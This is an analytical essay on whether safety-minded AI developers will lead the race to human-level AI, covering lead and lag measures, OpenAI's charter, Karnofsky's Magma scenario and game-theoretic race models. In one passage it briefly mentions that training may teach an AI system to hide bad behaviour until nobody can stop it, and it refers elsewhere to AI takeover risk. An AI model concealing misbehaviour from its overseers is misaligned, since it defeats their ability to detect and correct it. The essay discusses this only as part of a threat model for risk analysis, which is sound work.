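# Will careful developers reach human-level AI first? What decides who leads, and by how much

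## The assumption and where it comes from

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Several companies are trying to build it, and they differ in how seriously they take the possibility that it could do great harm. Many plans for a good outcome assume that an organisation that takes the danger seriously will get there first, and will have enough time to make its system safe before a less careful rival catches up. Whether careful developers will lead, and by how much, is an open question.

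These plans chiefly aim to prevent harm from misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend. The alignment problem is the technical problem of building powerful systems that behave as intended, and researchers disagree widely about how hard it is. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who has written several of the main texts on the subject, thought in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023) that the problem might be trivial for systems of roughly human level, or might equally be "fiendishly hard". If alignment takes extra work, a developer that skips it will build powerful systems sooner. The damage from a badly misaligned system would reach far beyond the company that built it, so a careful company that waits until its own system is safe protects nobody if a rival releases an unsafe one a month later.

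A second reason is that human-level AI could do research, including research on AI. Karnofsky argued that a small lead for cautious developers could grow into a large, compounding advantage, since their systems could work on alignment, computer security and detecting dangerous projects elsewhere. A reckless developer's lead could grow just as much in the same way. He also took seriously an estimate that far more capable systems might come only months after human-level AI, in which case a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

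### Terms

Writers define human-level AI somewhat differently. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Karnofsky has preferred the term "transformative AI", meaning systems that could automate everything people do to advance science and technology. A system might meet his definition but not OpenAI's, because much valuable work is not research. A forecast about one therefore needs adjusting before it can be applied to the other.

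The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time. A careful developer is an organisation that gives up some speed or profit to reduce the risk of serious harm. An organisation that is sincerely worried but gives up nothing does not meet this definition, and neither does one that avoids harm only through luck. Karnofsky made a similar distinction in his playbook, where he used "safe actors" to include developers who turn out safe because alignment took little effort or because they were lucky. A company or state laboratory in any country can be a careful developer.

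The distance between two developers can be measured as a lag or a lead, which are easy to confuse. The lag is how long ago the leader built a model as good as the follower's best model today. The lead is how long the follower will take to match what the leader has today. The two are equal if the follower takes as long to make that progress as the leader did, and they differ when progress speeds up.

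Suppose the leader's best model scored 100 on a capability index in January of one year and 110 the next January, when the follower's best model reached 100. The lag is twelve months. If the follower also gains ten points a year, it will take another twelve months to reach 110, so the lead is twelve months too. But if better research tools now double everyone's pace to twenty points a year, the follower will reach 110 in July, which makes the lead only six months. The lag in January is still twelve months, because it depends on how fast the leader moved in the past.

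Let A(t) and B(t) be the capability of the leader's and the follower's best models at time t. The lag is the ℓ for which A(t − ℓ) = B(t), and the lead is the d for which B(t + d) = A(t). Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, measure the lag. The lead is a forecast, but a safety plan has to be based on it, because a leader that stopped improving its models today would have d months before the follower caught up. The lead can also be longer than the lag, as it will be if the follower loses access to advanced chips and slows down.

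### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an early and much-quoted version of the assumption. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, with a typical trigger being "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

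The promise can work without OpenAI winning, as long as another careful developer is ahead. It would then lengthen that developer's lead, because OpenAI would leave the race and its people would join the leader's effort. However, the charter does not define the hardest part, which is what counts as a value-aligned or safety-conscious project, and it names no outside judge. A company that believes it is the most careful of all would therefore never have to decide that the condition had been met.

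This clause is in tension with another in the charter, which says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any effect on what AGI does to society, since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The company thus committed both to keep up with the frontier and to stand aside for the right leader. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later repeated the second commitment, listing it among the arrangements meant to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome.

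In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published a new statement of the company's principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which neither repeated the promise nor withdrew it. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) drew attention to the omission. Altman wrote more loosely that he expected "periods where we need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before OpenAI went further. That wording includes no trigger and no commitment to stop competing. Altman's first principle was that OpenAI would resist the concentration of power in a few hands, which fits poorly with putting all of the company's support behind a single front-runner.

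The old charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, when OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its work. By November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* had proposed a starting point for safety standards that developers would share, and had described competition as one of the things that keep power from concentrating.

### A race through a minefield

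Karnofsky illustrated the assumption in 2022 by comparing AI developers to people racing through a minefield. Each hopes to stay ahead, but anyone who moves too quickly may set off a mine, and one mine is enough to endanger them all. He distinguished cautious actors, who take misalignment very seriously, from incautious ones, who do not. Cautious actors must move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them, but slowly enough to avoid causing a disaster themselves.

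Karnofsky also assumed that the dangers would be hard to detect. Training a system out of bad behaviour may teach it to hide that behaviour until nobody can stop it. A company could then do enough ordinary safety work to sell its product with confidence and still not know whether the system is dangerous. Karnofsky thought this uncertainty would tempt each developer to conclude that its own systems were safer than everyone else's and that it should therefore go ahead.

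He hoped that, at any given moment, cautious actors together would have the power to "contain" incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by limiting the damage. This is a weaker condition than one careful company winning. Some of the measures he listed protect a lead, such as guarding a model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. Others reduce the need for a lead. Cautious companies might make deals with each other, including mergers, or produce evidence of danger convincing enough to make incautious developers cautious. Governments might monitor large projects and intervene.

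Karnofsky was concerned about the number of developers as well as their order. Even if safety added only about ten per cent to the effort of building a powerful system, he found the situation nerve-wracking, because so many different players might try to build one and any of them could skip the safety work. A careful leader solves this problem only if it can use the time it has to change what the other developers do.

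### Magma and the plans that followed

Karnofsky used a thought experiment to work out what a careful leader should do with that time. He imagined a company called Magma (a name borrowed from the AI risk analyst Ajeya Cotra) that has good reason to think it can develop transformative AI within a year. Magma has more than six months, but less than two years, to take special precautions before there is much chance of anyone else deploying a comparable system.

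Magma may release a misaligned system if it acts, but someone less careful may release one if Magma waits. In the first phase, before it can trust its own systems, Magma works on alignment, tightens security and seeks agreements with other companies. It shares some findings widely, such as evidence of risk, and withholds others that would help careless developers catch up. The second phase begins once Magma has reason to trust some of its systems. It uses them to do more alignment research, find security holes and watch for dangerous projects, and each round of this work is supposed to preserve careful developers' advantage. If the plan succeeds, misalignment is no longer the main worry in the third phase, although people and governments may still try to use the technology to seize power.

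Karnofsky also considered what Magma should do if the plan was failing. Magma might urge governments to suppress dangerous projects, by force if necessary. As a last resort, it might deploy a system that carried a real risk of catastrophe if it believed others were about to deploy something worse. He wanted a high bar for that decision, because any developer is likely to be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it acts first.

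This scenario assumes much of what is in dispute. Magma is in the lead, and Karnofsky assumed that it was a good actor in its conduct as well as its intentions. He did so openly, to lay out the options, so the scenario gives no reason to expect a real company to be in Magma's position. It is useful for showing what a developer could do with the time a lead would provide.

Later writers kept the structure but varied how much time was available. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted plans by how much political will each requires. At the ambitious end, countries cooperate closely and the transition takes a decade. In Plan C, a leading company spends its own lead on safety and then quickly hands the work over to AI systems. Greenblatt expected the results might be "janky". Plan D has almost no institutional support, only a small team inside the company with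 a limited share of its computing power. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes a leader one to twelve months ahead, whose management is inclined to press on and to accept a large chance of an AI takeover to improve its odds of winning. It concedes that a plan with those resources does not ensure a high degree of safety.

| Plan | Who secures the time | Time available |
|---|---|---|
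| Karnofsky's Magma | The leading company | More than 6 months, less than 2 years |
| Greenblatt, Plan A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| Greenblatt, Plan C | The leading company | 2–9 months |
| AI2040 roadmap | The leading company | 1–12 months |

Among the three plans that rely on a company alone, the longest window is more than ten times the shortest. Work that fits comfortably into eighteen months may be impossible in one month.

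### The argument for being at the frontier

Companies that present themselves as safety-minded have had to explain why they build the technology they worry about. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest version of the answer. Its central claim is that safety research needs frontier models. It argues that large models differ in kind from small ones, and that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how any method changes with scale. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably also have to come from large models.

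Anthropic acknowledged that this creates a trade-off. Research done for safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. As one way of handling this, the company says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy it once the gap to the best public models had narrowed.

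Another argument is that a careful developer can influence the others. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* says the company aims to constantly set the industry's bar for safety and drive others to do the same. Karnofsky argued in more detail in his playbook that a careful company that is even moderately competitive can earn money for alignment research, work out security and governance practices that others then copy, and give people who care about the problem experience that makes them influential elsewhere. He thought it need not speed up the race much if it releases nothing more advanced than what its rivals have already released. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He has since joined Anthropic himself, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* shows.

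These arguments call for different positions in the race. A company must be near the front to study frontier models and set an example, but it could do both from second or third place. Only Karnofsky's further hope, that a lead of several months would allow huge amounts of automated alignment research, requires it to be first. The first two arguments might therefore justify a careful company's existence even if careful developers don't reach human-level AI first.

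The chief objection, which Karnofsky raised himself, is about trust. Until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten everyone, a company's leaders can always argue that they must move as fast as possible now to stay relevant and do good later. He knew of no failsafe way to tell whether they meant it. The difficulty is clearer in *Planning for extreme AI risks*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, which also uses the example of Magma. It advises the company to scale its capabilities aggressively until AI has sped up AI software research severalfold, perhaps more than threefold, while spending most of its safety resources on preparation. An outside observer would have trouble telling a company that followed this advice from one that simply wanted to win.

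### Four claims inside the assumption

The assumption combines four claims, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. Outsiders can tell careful developers from the others. The evidence is in published safety policies, independent assessments, and whether companies keep commitments that become expensive.
2. A careful developer will be first. This turns on measured gaps between models, access to chips, the spread of better methods, forecasts, and precedents from other technologies.
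3. Its lead will be long enough for the safety work needed. Here the relevant evidence is the speed at which followers catch up, set against estimates of how long the work would take.
4. It will use the lead for that work. Mathematical models of races, experiments with human players, the cost of slowing down and the past conduct of developers all bear on this.

Caution comes in degrees, which complicates the first and last claims. *Ten people on the inside* describes a demanding standard that would make overall risk minimal if every developer followed it, but says competition will probably keep them from doing so. A company may thus be more careful than its rivals and still spend too little of its lead on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written an essay calling for developers to pace the frontier, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety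 work can keep up. Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that the essay drew rare agreement from rival companies.

The claims also affect one another. Caution by definition means giving up some speed or profit, so the more a developer gives up, the harder it should be for that developer to be first. Some of the loss may be recoverable. Karnofsky thought that less cautious companies might struggle to attract the best staff and customers. Cutting corners early to gain a lead, as in the advice to Magma, raises the second probability but may lower the fourth, if the people and habits that produced the lead are poorly suited to stopping.

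A plan that needs all four claims to be true is less likely to succeed than any one of them is to be true. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes this point about Google's safety plan of April 2025, in which it counts eight conditions. For illustration, if each of the four claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the ones before it were, the chance of all four being true would be about 41 per cent. At 60 per cent each, it would be about 13 per cent. Even if the assumption is false, catastrophe might not follow. Alignment might prove easy, or governments might impose the same precautions on every developer, and in either case it would matter much less who reached human-level AI first.

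## What mathematical models of AI races predict

The company leading the race to human-level AI may be unable to use its lead to improve safety, because each precaution lets its competitors gain on it. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide, to work out how much safety a leader would choose if every developer pursued its own interests and anticipated what the others would do. Most of this work bears on whether a careful leader could use its lead, and some also bears on whether a careful developer would be in the lead at all.

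*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a short model that later writers have adapted. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute first released the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds AI first. Reducing safety by 0.1 therefore helps a team as much as having 0.1 more capability.

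The winner's system works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions matter, because no other team builds a system. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds that victory. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds it as bad as a disaster.

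All the teams in the model have the same enmity and dislike of disaster, so no team is inherently more careful than another. They differ only in capability, and a team chooses more safety than another only because its capability allows it. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the race's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could gain by changing only its own. They suggested that in practice teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

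### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. Or it can cut its own precautions until its score passes the leader's. Since it is D behind in capability, it needs a safety level just below s − D. A winner's expected payoff equals its safety level, so overtaking is worth just under s − D. Overtaking pays if

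s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The follower therefore prefers to undercut the leader if the leader's safety level is above D/e. If D/e is 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety without being undercut.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is 0.25, which leaves a 75 per cent chance of disaster. At that level, the follower would get (1 − 0.8) × 0.25 = 0.05 by standing aside and just under 0.05 by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the follower could overtake with a safety level just below 0.1, which is worth more than the 0.06 it would get by letting the leader win. Either doubling the gap to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.4 would raise the leader's limit to 0.5.

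This agrees with the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, which gives the leader's safety as the gap divided by enmity (D/e) but leaves out the algebra. The argument shows only that the leader's safety can't exceed this level. A follower that expects to lose anyway gains nothing from its own precautions, and if it dropped them all, the leader would have to lower its safety to D to stay in front. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives a reason to expect the higher figure. It shows that a more general model, in which luck also affects who wins, has exactly one equilibrium. As the role of luck approaches zero, the leader's safety approaches D/e and the follower's approaches (1 − e)D/e. In the first example, the follower's level is 0.05, just low enough that the leader would fall behind if it took more precautions.

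The leader can choose a safety level of 0.25, slightly more than its lead of 0.2, without being overtaken, because the follower also wants to avoid a disaster. This difference disappears when enmity reaches 1.

Only the follower's enmity matters in this derivation, so a leader with no ill will toward its rival faces the same limit. If the leader stood aside, the follower would win with a safety level of 0.05, so even a leader that only wanted to avoid disaster would do better to continue at 0.25. Karnofsky's last resort, in which a careful company deploys a dangerous system to forestall a worse one, follows directly from this arithmetic.

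### More teams, and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues modeled many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. A high µ means capability matters much more than corner-cutting. They compared races in which teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; races in which each team knows only its own; and races in which everyone's capability is public.

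The first case is the simplest to solve. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But its system is also less safe by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when es/µ = 1/n, which gives a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1. When teams know their own capability x, each chooses x/(en − e + 1), also capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leader chooses D/e.

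Setting µ to 2 in their formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because they shrink the lead. The average gap between the best team and the second best is µ/(n + 1), so with µ at 2, going from two teams to five halves the gap from 0.67 to 0.33. But extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, adding three teams to a two-team race cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

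Surprisingly, risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. At high enmity, it is usually highest when every team's capability is public, because the leader cuts its precautions whenever it sees a rival close behind. If each team knows only its own capability, risk is high only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak. When both enmity and µ are low, however, private information can be riskier than public information.

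Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that the result depends on how much luck there is in the race. In the original model a team with a minutely higher score wins for certain. They replaced that rule with

probability that team 1 wins = exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where k is a team's score and m is the race's decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 6, a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 77 per cent of the time, and at a decisiveness of 1 it wins only 55 per cent of the time. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a small cut in safety buys a larger improvement in the odds.

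Teams that learn about a rival may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and drop their precautions. In the paper's worked example, the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is above about 6, so below that level public information is safer than private. The authors suggested that decisiveness is likely to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Accurate public rankings of the leading developers could therefore be harmful if human-level AI comes from enlarging systems that companies already know how to build, but they might help if it depends on ideas nobody has had yet.

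Another version of the model is more troubling for plans that rely on a careful winner, because the team in second place can cause a disaster even if the winner's system is safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues made the risk depend on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, as it would if several developers ran dangerous tests along the way. Each team then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. When neither team knows its own or the other's capability, enmity is 0.8 and both teams' precautions count equally, their formula implies up to 40 per cent less safety than when only the winner's precautions count.

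### If unsafe work is faster

In the original model, the most capable team wins whatever information the teams have, and teams adjust their caution to their circumstances. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead treated caution as a habit and asked which habits would win. Their race has W steps, which a safe developer completes in W rounds, paying a cost for precautions in each round. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and works v times as fast, so it finishes in W/v rounds. The faster developer earns a small benefit each round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. Developers that tie split the proceeds.

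An unsafe developer has probability p of suffering a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If someone discovers that it is being unsafe, it earns nothing for that round.

If v is 1.5 and the race has 100 steps, the unsafe developer finishes after about 67 rounds, when a safe developer that started at the same point still has a third of the work left. The safe developer always loses unless the unsafe one has a setback. This is the selection problem. If carelessness makes developers faster, the winner of a race is more likely to be careless than a typical competitor is. A careful developer could win with a head start, but in this example it would have to begin more than a third of the way to the finish.

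Setbacks can also solve the problem, and Han and colleagues calculated how likely they would need to be. They modelled a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy successful behaviour. Some always work safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's previous move. In a short race, where the final prize is much larger than the benefits along the way, everyone would be better off working safely if p were above 1 − 1/v, but safe behaviour spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v).

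These thresholds come from comparing payoffs per round. Two safe developers split the prize over W rounds, while two unsafe ones split it over W/v rounds. Each unsafe developer therefore earns v times as much per round, but keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Universal safety is better if v(1 − p) is below 1, which gives the first threshold. The second is higher because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If a safe developer's half-share per round counts as 1, safe work earns 1 against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one, while unsafe work earns 2v(1 − p) against a safe opponent and v(1 − p) against an unsafe one. If the two kinds of opponent are equally likely, safe work earns more on average only when 3v(1 − p) is below 1.

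At a speed advantage of 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them a dilemma zone, where all the developers would gain from universal safety but drift towards unsafe work. Below 33 per cent, the developers as a group do better by taking the risk. Willingness to reciprocate does not help in short races. In very long ones, the regular benefits matter more than the distant prize. Safe and reciprocating developers took over in these races when the chance of a setback was 60 per cent.

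The copying in this model suits an industry where companies compete many times and learn from the results, but a race to human-level AI might happen only once, between a handful of companies. Even without copying, a race would favor unsafe companies if working unsafely sped them up enough to outweigh any head start careful companies had. The model assumes this speed advantage instead of estimating it. Careful companies' disadvantage could be small if precautions take little time, or if those companies recruit better researchers, as Karnofsky thought they might.

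### Leads that make followers reckless

In the original two-team race, a longer lead never reduces safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper about rival states, finds conditions under which a lead raises the risk. In its model, two players move through three levels of knowledge, advancing by chance as time passes. In each period, a player can wait or try to use the technology. A player that tries can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or, once past the first level, a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. At the third level, the technology is perfectly safe.

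A follower with very weak technology will usually wait, because even a reckless attempt would probably fail. Two evenly matched players may also hold back, since each can have a good chance of winning with a version it has learned to control. A follower is dangerous when it hates losing and its technology is just good enough to win with some luck. Its limited knowledge makes any attempt risky, but waiting probably means defeat. The leader may respond by deploying a riskier version of its own, to finish the race before the follower causes a disaster.

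In those conditions, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up. If enmity is moderate or the follower's technology is poor, the risk rises, because a follower that was waiting now has something worth deploying. A developer with a modest lead over a hostile and competent rival may therefore be in a worse position than one that is level with it or far ahead. In some of the three-player versions that Stafford and colleagues ran, two leaders and one follower were safer than a lone leader or a three-way tie.

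Their other main result is that safety research can increase the overall risk, because it can lead players to use technology they would otherwise have left alone. In one example, with enmity at 0.3 and a risk of disaster just above 20 per cent for each full-power attempt, there is an equilibrium in which neither side deploys anything while one is behind, and both use only the weaker version once they are level. If the risk per attempt is below about 17 per cent, both sides deploy at full power at every stage. Research that cut this risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

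This happens only over a certain range. Once the players are going to deploy at full power anyway, every further improvement reduces the risk, and bitter rivals reach that point sooner. Even so, the effect complicates the plan for Magma, Karnofsky's imagined front-runner, to share some of its safety findings widely, because a partial solution to alignment might lead a hesitant follower to think its system is safe enough to use.

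### One careful company against a common rule

None of these models measures a lead in months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), released in November, puts dates on the race. It follows three identical companies through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a constant share of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. Compute doubles every six months. Danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake, but arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

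A company that slows down by itself reduces only the danger from its own system, which is a third of the total, and it gives its rivals a head start. If all three slow down together, the whole danger falls and nobody loses ground. Gan expresses the difference as a hurdle: how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. Under a common rule the hurdle is r, the monthly rate at which companies discount future profits. For a company in a race it is

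Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's numbers, the common rule's hurdle is 0.25 per cent a month and the racing hurdle is 8.3 per cent, or 33 times as high. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of that.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
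|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A single careful company achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cut its capability research to 0.06 per cent, the level the common rule would set, the other two would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the improvement under the common rule. If one company made a milder cut, to 10 per cent, the risk would fall to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three were held to that limit. The company alone would then achieve about 30 per cent of the possible improvement, only a slightly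 larger share than with the stricter cut.

Gan's formulas also imply that the careful company would arrive after 69 months and its rivals after about 20, which would reduce the careful company's chance of winning the prize from one in three to roughly one in eighty. This is another form of the selection problem, since the company that restrains itself most is the least likely to finish first.

Requiring more safety work without limiting speed helps only partly. When Gan raised the share of compute that every company used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing companies increased their capability research to 75 per cent and the chance of catastrophe was still 54 per cent. Gan applied this reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six American technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit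 the pace of development, so in the model each company still has as much to gain from speed.

Publishing all capability findings immediately would have a larger effect. If every company did this, none could get ahead, and in theory all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case because real releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach rivals abroad.

In Gan's model, companies race harder when they have more competitors, even though each new competitor brings its own compute. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), whose work Gan contrasts with this result, instead gave the industry a fixed pool of resources. They found that dividing the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. In their model, giving each firm more resources brings human-level AI sooner, but whether it also raises the danger depends on the size of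 the market. Both papers suggest that a careful leader is better placed with one serious rival than with several.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), as Gan summarises them, studied two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms may race for ever if the risk is low, but will not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. *Racing to the Precipice* found that ignorance is safest, although the teams in its model choose their precautions only once and have no agreement to keep. Gan points out that a secret advance improves the odds of a company that breaks a common rule, so companies that have agreed to slow down need to see what the others are doing. Armstrong and colleagues conceded in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

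Gan's inputs are illustrative assumptions, and Gan describes the paper's numbers as a scenario. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a risk scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that this would be their best choice. The model therefore takes the 18-month race as given and calculates how much longer the companies would take under a common rule. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule would still cut the risk to about 4 per cent, but the difference between racing and coordinating would shrink from 69 percentage points to 21.

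The benefit of delay also depends on assuming that safety research keeps producing results as long as companies give it time. In the model, a year of safety research at the normal level reduces the hazard at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. If the research produced nothing, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so racing companies would not choose to do it and a common rule would not require it.

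The paper also leaves out the situation that matters most for a plan like Magma's. Its three companies start level and keep a constant research share, so none ever has a six-month lead, and none can race at first and slow down near the end. The paper finds that restraint by one company helps little, but this applies to a company that gives up its position from the start. A company that had already built a long lead might do better.

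### Supplying the missing numbers

A real leader could use the D/e rule only if it knew how large its lead was in the model's units. The model measures capability and safety on the same scale, so a gap of 0.2 means that the follower could catch up by abandoning a fifth of all possible precautions. Converting a six-month lead into these units requires knowing how much time a developer would save by abandoning all of them. If it would save a year, the gap is 0.5, and the leader can maintain a safety level of about 0.63 against a rival with an enmity of 0.8. If it would save two months, the leader can be completely safe. The models do not provide that conversion or the length of any actual lead. Enmity is just as hard to measure, and may be quite different between two companies in one city than between two governments.

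The models also cannot identify careful developers. Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Gan all gave every competitor the same values, so if one behaves better than the others, it is because of its position in the race. Han and colleagues defined some developers as safe from the start. None of these models includes a company's charter or past conduct. They can show that a well-meaning leader would be under pressure to cut corners if it had a close and hostile rival, but not which companies are well-meaning or which would give in to that pressure.

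The models also don't allow for honest mistakes about the danger. Every team in *Racing to the Precipice* knows exactly how likely its own system is to cause a disaster, whereas Karnofsky expected developers to be unsure and to give themselves the benefit of the doubt. A follower that thinks its system is safer than it is will undercut the leader on safety sooner than the formula implies, and a leader that makes the same mistake will stop taking precautions too early. Experiments with human players can test some of this behaviour, but they can't measure any real company's lead.

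## Experiments and exercises with human players

Researchers have tested whether people behave as game theory predicts by having volunteers play simple race games for small sums of money, and by having people who know the field play the roles of AI companies and governments for an afternoon.

### A race for two pounds

The 2019 model by Han and colleagues assumed that unsafe developers work faster than safe ones. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tried a version of it on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, paired them at random and told each to act for a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more than Safe, whatever the other player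 did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Anyone who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the player's group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing those earnings. The screen showed players their own risk and their rival's.

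The main analysis covers 338 participants and the 2,888 choices they made from the second round onwards. The last two columns of the table follow from the game's rules and give each player's expected points if both players always chose the same way.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Expected points, both always Safe | Expected points, both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
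| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. The two groups behaved almost identically, although the experiment was too small to rule out a slight difference. The researchers also expected people's general taste for risk to help explain their choices. They measured it beforehand by offering six coin-flip gambles, from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, but it did not predict how people raced.

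Players in the 10 per cent group chose Unsafe more often, and the difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages. But the researchers added this group after seeing the early results, and recruited it from a different mix of countries. About 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

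This indifference to risk lowered the players' expected scores. With the maximum at 90 per cent, two players who always chose Safe could expect more than eight times as many points as two who always chose Unsafe, yet most choices were Unsafe. This may be partly because choosing Safe scores poorly against a reckless rival. Someone who always chose Safe against a player who always chose Unsafe could expect only 5.4 points, less than the 7 from also choosing Unsafe. In the previous section's models, competitors adjust their precautions smoothly as the danger changes. If developers responded as weakly as these players did, better evidence of danger would slow a race less than the models imply.

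### Responding to a rival

The data supported neither prediction, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because a researcher who tries enough of them will find some by chance.

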